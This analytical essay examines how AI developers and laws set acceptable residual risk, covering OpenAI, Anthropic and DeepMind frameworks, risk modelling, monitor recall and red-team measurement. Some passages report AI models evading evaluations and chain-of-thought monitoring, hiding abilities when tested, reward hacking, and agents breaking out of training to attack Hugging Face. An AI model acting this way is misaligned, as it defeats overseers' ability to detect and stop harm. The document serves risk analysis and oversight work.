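The Californian law sets a threshold for the severity of harm but no acceptable probability. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they review both before deployment. They must then follow the framework, and the state can penalise them if they don't. A developer with a lenient framework could therefore comply more easily than one with a strict framework.

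New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The bill the state legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts are used to interpreting it, and the developer would not have made the decision alone. The amended Act follows California's approach instead.

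### What "sufficiently minimize" means at OpenAI

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's main policy on severe harm, which defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could open new ones. At the High level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys the model. At the Critical level, they must also do so during development.

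The levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these areas because the risks are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The "net new" criterion makes the selection partly a test of marginal risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. So OpenAI is both the developer and the risk owner, though much of the risk falls on people outside the company.

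The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". Suppose the software agent still faces 10 groups of attackers a year and stops 99% of them, but its help raises a group's chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000:

10 × 1% × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000 a year

One reviewer might judge this risk sufficiently minimized because the safeguards stop almost everyone. Another might object that it is 20 times the limit of 1 in 200,000 that the imaginary regulator set for hazard B. They could agree on every figure and still disagree about the verdict, because "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

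Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. One of its models, Astra, had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a substantial overhead for one safeguard, but without a rule like gross disproportion, an outsider cannot say whether OpenAI should have accepted more or could have accepted less.

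### Tiers, margins and a written justification

OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to show how it meets the Californian law and the European Code. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has more detail on residual risk. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. In the CBRN category, OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats:

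| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Give little more help than public information does, or give minor help to experts |
| 2 | Give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known threat |
| 3 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention |

OpenAI measures the help in tier 2 against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise with each competitor's release.

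The tiers for loss of control are harder to use. A tier 2 model can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers). This makes it the model evaluators are most likely to place in tier 1 by mistake. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

OpenAI gives two examples of how it judges a model's capabilities cautiously. It treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule out that the model has done so, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a one-time capability test as the minimum the model can do, because people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Both rules make stronger safeguards more likely when a model's capabilities are in doubt, but OpenAI gives no comparable rule for doubt about whether the safeguards work.

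If the residual risk is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced it. If the risk is within those levels, the model may go on to further development, internal use and release. The document does not define the levels, and they cannot be inferred from the tiers, because two models in the same tier may have very different safeguards and so leave very different risks. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a threshold has been reached as a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

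More usefully, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. A reviewer who read this justification could check whether any of those conditions had occurred. The claim for hazard A has a similar condition, since it no longer applies if the agent performs more than 10 million tasks a year.

OpenAI's wording also shows why a reviewer should compare a company's definitions with the law's. OpenAI refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas California's definition also includes serious injuries. An incident with 20 deaths and 100 serious injuries would meet California's definition but not reach OpenAI's figure. OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", so it may intend to cover such incidents too.

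Harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, has no settled tiers. OpenAI says it is at an early stage in assessing this risk and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it makes the Code's requirement to judge overall risk hard to meet, because one of the risks has no estimate.

### How Anthropic argues that a risk is "very low"

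In its Risk Reports, Anthropic uses evidence about its models to argue for a verdict, which it states in words. For example, in its pilot report on sabotage, published in October 2025, it assessed whether Claude Opus 4, acting on its own goals, might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, dangerous goals, and moderately confident that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. It did not consider this enough, so it also examined specific ways sabotage might happen. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with that risk level. The report supported keeping Opus 4 in use, but it could not have informed the decision to release the model, which had been on sale since May.

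The step from two moderate confidences to a very low risk depends on whether both could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose "moderately confident" means 80% for each. If the two judgements fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 4%:

20% × 20% = 4%

But if the model can recognise a test, it might hide both its goals and its abilities. The two judgements would then fail together, and the chance of both being wrong could be as high as 20%. Neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe, because a model with dangerous goals and abilities would still need an opportunity and would have to get past other safeguards. To understand what "very low" means, a reader has to ask about common causes of error as well as the confidence in each point.

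Anthropic has since published further reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), links to a redacted version of one from August 2026. Redaction may be necessary, since details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it, but the public then cannot follow every step from the evidence to the verdict.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI for revealing facts that embarrass the companies. The same critic doubts that anyone could specify a report that a less willing company would find hard to game. Anthropic itself wrote a separate framework to comply with the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, alongside it. thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will give the law one document and use another for its real decisions. OpenAI also has two documents,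 although it explains openly how they overlap. A reviewer should therefore ask which document governed a particular release.

Google DeepMind relies on safety cases more directly. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a safety case before the general release of any model that reaches a "critical capability level", and an internal governance body has to find the case adequate. A reader may still have to supply a threshold for severe harm, as Barrett and colleagues did.

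### Clauses about rivals

All three companies have written competition into their policies. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attaches four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
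- It must keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's.

These conditions are stricter than simply letting OpenAI match its competitors. An outsider could easily tell whether OpenAI had made a public acknowledgement. But OpenAI would decide whether the overall risk had increased "meaningfully", so a series of small adjustments could pass this test one at a time.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it no longer promises to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards and has no significant lead over a competitor. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

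Such clauses rest on the argument for measuring marginal risk and share its weakness, which is that the baseline can change. The same model with the same safeguards might go from unacceptable to acceptable because another developer released a model. A safety case that relies on such a clause should therefore also give the total risk.

### Safety cases before training

Until recently, these policies concentrated on the release of finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this in September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He wrote that OpenAI now prepares explicit safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. Preparing a safety case before such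 a run partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers begin their arguments too late to change the design.

Another, more immediate reason is that a model in training can already run programs and act on other computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before the agents were available to customers.

OpenAI published guidelines for this kind of training on 29 September. According to The Indian Express, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in an unintended and often risky way. They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments where models run, to find weaknesses. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and have a live monitor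 that can pause a run before it causes harm.

The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment of a model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A "safety case" at OpenAI may therefore not yet meet the standard that an engineer in those industries would expect.

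The proposal is also mostly a list of safeguards, and a safety case has to include an estimate of the risk that remains when they are in place. For example, OpenAI wants monitoring with high recall, meaning that the monitor catches a large share of the misaligned actions. Whether a given recall is adequate can depend on how often the model attempts them. A monitor that catches 99% will probably catch every attempt if a model tries something dangerous 10 times in a training run, but it will miss about 100 if the model tries 10,000 times.

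OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise that someone is testing them, and setting "blocking thresholds" for the results. This comes close to an acceptance criterion, because a result over the threshold would stop the work. The Indian Express reports no values for the thresholds, so another company could adopt the recommendation and set them at any level.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, extends the account from research to internal and external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says that OpenAI's safety-case process calls for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. The company concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain a capable model. It has since put several layers of barriers between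 frontier model training and the live internet.

The post gives one firm number. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no off switch of its own. An auditor could test the 35-second limit with a drill.

But the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the instruction. If a monitor takes 10 minutes to raise an alarm and a person takes another five to respond, the model can act for more than 15 minutes. The figure measures the performance of one safeguard, and a safety case would still have to explain how much harm a model could do in the whole interval.

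IT之家 also reports that employees can give models wider access after internal deployment, including to the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI then depends more on alignment and live monitoring. An argument that the risk was acceptable during training would not cover this stage, even though the model had not changed.

### The essays of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common limits for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for "evolving limits" on how far AI surpasses people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

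They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. If a better model gives it 1 in 4, the perplexity is 4. In general:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct pieces)

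A shared measure would help, because one company's "High" capability may be another's tier 2. Different laboratories can calculate perplexity on the same text, provided they count tokens in the same way. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but it does not measure what harm the model could do. A company could make an unchanged model far more dangerous by giving it better tools, without lowering its perplexity. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

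At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on "monitorability", meaning whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called on 22 November for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold. But Altman and Brockman don't say what perplexity should mark the first threshold, or what share of dangerous behaviour a monitor should catch. They write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and that applying any standard will require some judgement.

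On the same day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to "precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them "very small". This accepts some residual risk without giving a figure. Kent's criticism of the RHIC physicists applies here too, because a chance that sounds very small may still be too high when everyone is exposed to it.

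Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed, because developers can change it through training, testing and restraint. He is right, but the risk from a chemical plant also depends on what people do, and regulators still ask its operator how much risk will remain once all the planned safety measures are in place.

Amodei's proposals for legislation, summarised in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, would take some of the judgement away from companies. Developers would have to assess risks before internal use as well as before sale. Government agencies or authorised third parties would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also stop the training of a model that exceeded a capability threshold without matching safeguards. An agency with this power would be closer to HSE than anything in current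 American law, but it would still need a definition of "unacceptable".

thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. The same question arises about Anthropic's own decisions. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its next model because it now requires "a higher standard of alignment and security". The passage does not say what the standard is, so a reader could not tell when Anthropic had met it.

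### Can developers give a number?

Outside reviewers have criticised the lack of numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, found in 2025 that no developer's framework stated an acceptable level of residual risk. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks between 8% and 35% against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had defined a quantitative risk tolerance.

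Such scores measure what companies have written, and a company with careful practices might describe them badly. Companies have also revised their documents since. But the criticism about residual risk still applies to OpenAI's framework of May 2026, which repeatedly mentions acceptable levels but never states one.

Developers reply that the science does not yet support such numbers. A model's abilities can change unexpectedly between versions, there are few past disasters to count, and test results may not carry over to real use. OpenAI's comparison with aviation and nuclear power is a version of this argument. A false number could be worse than none, because a reader might trust "1 in 10 million" more than the evidence justifies.

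This is a good reason to distrust an estimate but a weaker reason not to state a limit, because a limit is a decision about how much risk people should have to bear, not a prediction. HSE's limit based on Canvey Island, for example, would have meant the same even if the engineers' estimates had been poor. If a developer published a limit and then admitted it could not show that its model met the limit, the public would learn something important.

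OpenAI already estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to its governance framework. It could publish these estimates as wide ranges, with the reasons for doubt, if they are good enough to inform a decision. If they are too poor to publish, a reader may fairly ask how much they should count towards judging the risk acceptable.

Without a published limit, someone who wants to release a model can interpret "acceptable" to suit the result. This weakens an objection developers might raise to publishing one, which is that it would tempt their staff to produce an estimate just below the limit, as Koessler and colleagues warn.

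### What an outsider could check

Even without a number for the remaining risk, some criteria are easier to check than others:

| Criterion | What an outsider could check | What would remain a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | Whether the developer has published a framework and reports that match it | Whether private decisions followed the framework |
| European Code of Practice | Whether the public summary has measurable tiers | Whether the safety margin was large enough |
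| OpenAI's tier 2 for CBRN weapons | How much a model helps novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | How much risk the safeguards leave |
| "Sufficiently minimize" | Whether OpenAI has published its findings | Whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| Verdicts in Anthropic's Risk Reports | Whether the verdict follows from the published evidence | The redacted evidence, and what "very low" means |
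| A threshold based on perplexity | The model's score on an agreed text | Whether the monitoring is good enough to go further |

Checking a model's abilities requires access to the model, sometimes without its safeguards, so members of the public could not do this. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them all the promised access, partly to protect intellectual property.

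Promises about conduct can be harder to check than tests. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in a personal newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model or will see the day training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are ready. The post still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic also reported it to investors in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Companies could make their safety claims more credible by putting them in documents for which they are legally liable.

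The software company could make its criterion for hazard B checkable without claiming to know the exact probability of a catastrophe. It could commit to releasing the agent only while three figures hold, rather than promising to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The figures, which together give the limit of 1 in 200,000 a year, are at most 10 groups of attackers, at least 99% of them stopped, and a rise of at most 1 in 20,000 in a group's chance of success. An evaluator could dispute each figure separately and ask for the evidence behind it.

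## Estimating the risk left after safeguards

The company worked backwards from a limit to get its three figures for hazard B, so they show only what would have to be true for the agent to meet that limit. The company still has to estimate the actual values. It can't do this by counting catastrophes, because the agent has not caused any, so it needs a risk model, which is an explicit chain of steps from the hazard to the harm with a probability or frequency for each step. Evidence about a single step is easier to find than evidence about the whole catastrophe.

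### From scenarios to a total

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt methods from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They multiply three quantities:

risk = how often someone starts the chain of events × chance that the whole chain succeeds × harm if it does

For a system with safeguards, an analyst could use this equation as follows:

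1. List the scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into steps that an expert can estimate.
3. Give each step a range, first without the AI system and then with its full help.
4. Subtract the risk without the system (the baseline) from the risk with it.
5. Reduce the difference by the share of attempts in which the safeguards deny help.
6. Add up the results for all the scenarios.

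Any list of risk scenarios is a selection from the possible ones. Murray and colleagues give sample lists of cyberattackers, targets and methods that would combine into 560 scenarios. They keep those that resemble past attacks or that AI seems likely to make easier, and drop unrealistic ones, such as an amateur hacker attacking a well-guarded defence target. They admit that this favours familiar kinds of attack.

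Dividing an attack into small steps makes each step easier to estimate, matches the steps more closely to particular tests of an AI system, and shows where a safeguard would do most good. But a finer model leaves out methods that nobody has written down, which an expert may allow for when estimating the chance of breaking into a network as a single step. Experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, and their combined estimate may then not describe any attack that could really happen.

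To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert and invented reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This gives some reassurance that reviewers would catch gross errors, but the test involved only one expert, and noticing three false figures doesn't show that the other nine were right.

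### The calculation for hazard B

Suppose the company's specialists now replace the earlier figures for hazard B with estimates. They expect five serious attempts a year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the agent and a 0.4% chance with its full help:

risk without the agent = 5 × 0.1% = 0.005 a year

risk with its full help = 5 × 0.4% = 0.02 a year

added risk = 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015 a year

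Without safeguards, the system would add an expected 0.015 catastrophes a year, or about one every 67 years. If the safeguards deny help in 90% of attempts, the other 10% add 0.0015 a year, or about one extra catastrophe every 670 years. If they deny help in 70% of attempts, the remaining risk is 0.0045 a year, which is three times as high because three times as many attempts get through.

The calculation assumes that the agent doesn't change the number of attempts. If its reputation attracted three more attackers a year, there would be eight attempts. Even with the better safeguards, each would have an average 0.13% chance of success, for a total risk of 0.0104 a year. The added risk would be 0.0054, more than with the weaker safeguards and no new attackers. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately for this reason, but they do not model how a higher chance of success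 would attract more attackers.

The average can also hide a weak point. Suppose four of the five attempts are cyberattacks and one involves a biological weapon:

| | Cyberattack | Biological weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Rise in the chance of success with full help | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | |
| Added risk without safeguards | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| Share of attempts denied help | 95% | 70% | 90% |
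| Added risk with safeguards | 0.0004 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 |

The safeguards still deny help in 90% of all attempts, but the remaining risk is 0.0025 instead of 0.0015, because they are weakest where the agent's help matters most. Based on the table, the company should work on the biological safeguards first.

Each of these figures is a guess, so each needs a range. Suppose the specialists are 90% sure of each of these ranges: between 2 and 12 attempts a year, between 0.1 and 1 percentage points added to the chance of success by the agent's full help, and between 5% and 30% of attempts getting through. Multiplying the three lowest figures gives 0.0001 a year, and multiplying the three highest gives 0.036, 360 times as much. All three guesses are unlikely to be far off in the same direction, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value at random from each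 range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent and each range is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 0.0003 and 0.01.

The average of those results is about 0.0033, more than twice the 0.0015 from multiplying the best guesses, because a few very high results pull the average up. A company that reports only its best guesses can therefore understate the risk it expects, even if every guess is reasonable.

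### Layers that fail together

Suppose the figure of 90% comes from two safeguards. The agent's training makes it refuse in 70% of attempts, and a separate monitor stops two thirds of attempts. The company multiplies the shares that each lets through:

30% × 1/3 = 10%

This is correct only if the monitor works as well on the attempts that get past the refusals as it does on the rest. Those attempts probably come from the more skilful attackers. If everyone who can beat the refusals can also beat the monitor, 30% of attempts get through and the monitor adds nothing. The remaining risk is then 0.0045 a year instead of 0.0015. The general rule is:

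chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

The error from assuming that layers fail independently grows as layers are added. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss one in 1,000. But if half of each layer's misses are the same attempts, made by attackers who know a trick that defeats all three, about 5% of attempts get through, which is 50 times as many.

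AI safeguards can fail together for many reasons. A developer may build the monitor from the same model as the agent, so that the same disguised request gets past both. One team may have trained both layers on the same list of harmful requests, leaving both with the same gaps. An attacker with a stolen employee account might bypass every layer at once.

The company can measure the overlap by attacking the layers together. If 300 of 1,000 test attempts get past the refusals and 180 of those also get past the monitor, 18% succeed, however well the monitor did when tested alone. The remaining risk would be 0.0027 a year.

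The attacker's steps are also dependent, because people who can manage one step are often better at the next. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier ones have. They also warn that if testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the model hides them, the estimates for every scenario will be too low. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter.

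### Measuring the effort that safeguards cost

The meaning of a figure like 90% also depends on what is being counted. Suppose the agent blocks 90% of harmful requests, and an attacker tries 10 wordings of the same request. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of working, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting an answer. The calculation for hazard B should use the share of attempts in which the attacker never gets useful help, counting all the rewordings as one attempt. That share may be far lower than the share of requests the agent blocks.

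Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, account for persistent attackers by measuring how long it takes to get around the safeguards. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to that harm, and the developer pays a red team (people who attack a system to test it) to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how long each tester takes. When a tester does something that would lead to a ban, the developer lets them continue but adds the time it would take to get a new account.

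Experts then estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with time, and how long novices would keep trying. If a novice would give up after 20 weeks and takes eight weeks to get round the safeguards, 12 weeks remain, so the chance of success is the same as for a novice with 12 weeks and an unprotected assistant. Clymer and colleagues multiply the average chance of success by the number of attempts and the damage from each success, then subtract the same figure for a world without the assistant. The result depends heavily on novices' persistence, because an eight-week delay would stop someone who would give up after six weeks but hardly affect someone prepared to keep trying for two years.

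Safeguards can also fail after release, for example if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. Clymer and colleagues simulate this and find that the risk takes three months to cross their threshold, because novices need time to use the model's help. A developer that can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act before the risk crosses the threshold. But the three months come from example settings, and the approach would not work for an attack that needs only a few requests or a few days.

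Clymer and colleagues list other assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold through only one route. The evidence that there is only one route is expert assessment, so the estimate would leave out any route the experts had overlooked. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally more useful than no model.

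### Asking experts for the missing numbers

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the SaferAI method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. SaferAI is the research organisation behind both papers. The researchers used public data to help estimate the baseline, although attackers rarely report failures and victims often hide successful attacks. They had to ask experts to estimate the effect of AI.

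Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each figure in the model, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. To link risk to test results, the experts estimated how likely attackers would be to succeed at a given step if a particular task were the hardest their AI system could solve. After answering alone, the experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their answers privately. This procedure, known as the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), helps prevent the most confident speaker from deciding the result, but each expert had to make about 50 estimates to cover a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms.

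The experts' answers differed more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, and those differences grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline.

To cover the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five invented cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so three factors that are each 70% lower make the final risk 97% lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk could be 10 or more times higher than the simulated experts' estimate.

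In two scenarios, AI as of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts expected clumsy tools to hinder skilled attackers. Another was that they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing the rare, very high values. A reader who saw only the averages might mistake this drop for an effect of AI.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The increase is 0.012 a year, close to the invented figure of 0.015 for hazard B before safeguards. These are medians, so individual experts' estimates may differ widely.

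### What one good experiment can settle

An experiment can replace some of these guesses. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* found that most studies of the subject were speculative or had immature methods. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

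Four of the 77 people with language models completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. But there were only nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. It gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through most of the procedures, but they did not finish more often. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the trial was too small to establish one. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

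The company could try these ratios in the calculation for hazard B, with a baseline of 0.1% and five attempts a year:

| Ratio of success with AI to success without | Added risk a year, before safeguards |
|---|---|
| 0.79 (observed) | Below zero |
| 1.42 (combined estimate) | 0.0021 |
| 2.62 (upper end of both ranges) | 0.0081 |
| 4 (the company's estimate) | 0.015 |

The company's ratio of 4 is higher than either range allows. It could still be right, because the trial's participants were novices with eight weeks, while a serious attacker might have training, money and a year. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and a newer agent may help more. But the company would have to give reasons for choosing 4, and saying that AI has improved since the trial doesn't show by how much.

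Laboratory success is also only one step towards an epidemic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had forecast the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology, so expertise in a subject does not guarantee good probability estimates. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's answers, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. This agreement makes the estimates look more reliable, but the forecasters could all have moved towards the wrong figure.

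### Hazards that nobody has listed

A risk model includes only the scenarios that someone thought of. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains why this problem is permanent for automated vehicles. Engineers cannot fully describe the world the vehicles will drive in, so their requirements and the tests based on them are incomplete. A general-purpose agent has an even wider range of uses.

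ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from a vehicle whose equipment works as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. It sorts scenarios into four groups, which would look like this for the software agent:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A customer asks the agent to tidy a folder | An attacker asks the agent to help plan an attack |
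| Unknown | Harmless uses that nobody has considered | Routes to harm that nobody has considered |

Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design. They look for the unknown ones through varied testing and early use, and each one they find becomes a known hazard. Before release, they need evidence that both groups are small enough.

The search can be systematic. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, describe a method from their work on a self-steering ferry. They write down what each part of the system guarantees and what it assumes about everything else, then ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions were true. For the agent, a guarantee might be that it never helps to plan an attack, assuming its monitor is running. That guarantee could still fail if an attacker spread harmless-looking requests over several accounts.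 McGeorge and Glomsrud also look beyond the system itself. For example, a driverless taxi that never hits anyone can still cause deaths by blocking an ambulance.

No search can show that the list is complete, so the type of acceptance criterion matters. A scenario-based criterion, such as a requirement to deny help in 95% of attempted cyberattacks, covers one listed situation. An overall criterion, such as the limit of 10 events a year for hazard A, covers all the harm, whatever its cause. Steamboats show the advantage of an overall criterion. McGeorge and Glomsrud cite 233 steamboat explosions that killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers took almost a century to understand why the boilers exploded, so they could not have listed the scenarios, but they could still count the explosions.

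The company can use both kinds of criterion for hazard A. If its model predicts two data losses a year and it records five, the model omits a cause or underestimates one. The scenario-based results then help the company find out which.

There are no occurrences of hazard B to count, and even several years without a catastrophe would set only a loose upper limit on the risk. The company could instead add an allowance for unlisted routes, which statisticians call a "leak" term. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. In a safety case, setting it to zero would amount to claiming that no other route exists. Suppose the listed routes add up to 0.0025 a year, and outside reviewers then find new ones that add 0.0005. The company has little reason to think that the next reviewers would find nothing, so it might allow a further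 0.0005 and report 0.0035. This allowance is a guess, and everybody may have missed the worst route, but it is easier to defend than zero.

### The charge of false precision

A critic can apply the developers' worry about false numbers to a figure like 0.0035. Some of the guesses behind it come from a few volunteers, and two reasonable groups can make guesses that differ tenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

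The usual alternative is to describe the risk in words, but these depend on the same guesses. Suppose two reviewers agree that attempts are "rare", the agent's help is "moderate", the safeguards are "strong" and the remaining risk is "low". If one takes "strong" to mean that the safeguards stop 90% of attempts and the other takes it to mean 70%, their estimates of the remaining risk differ by a factor of three, and neither will notice. Grades such as the integrity levels in ISO 26262 have the same weakness because, as Salem and colleagues point out, the standard does not state how much the safety measures must reduce the risk.

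Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks. If losses do not rise, someone has to re-examine the model, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any result. This advantage is smaller for hazard B, because no one will ever see enough catastrophes to check a rate of 0.0015 a year. Reviewers can still check some parts of the estimate, such as the share of test attempts that the safeguards stop.

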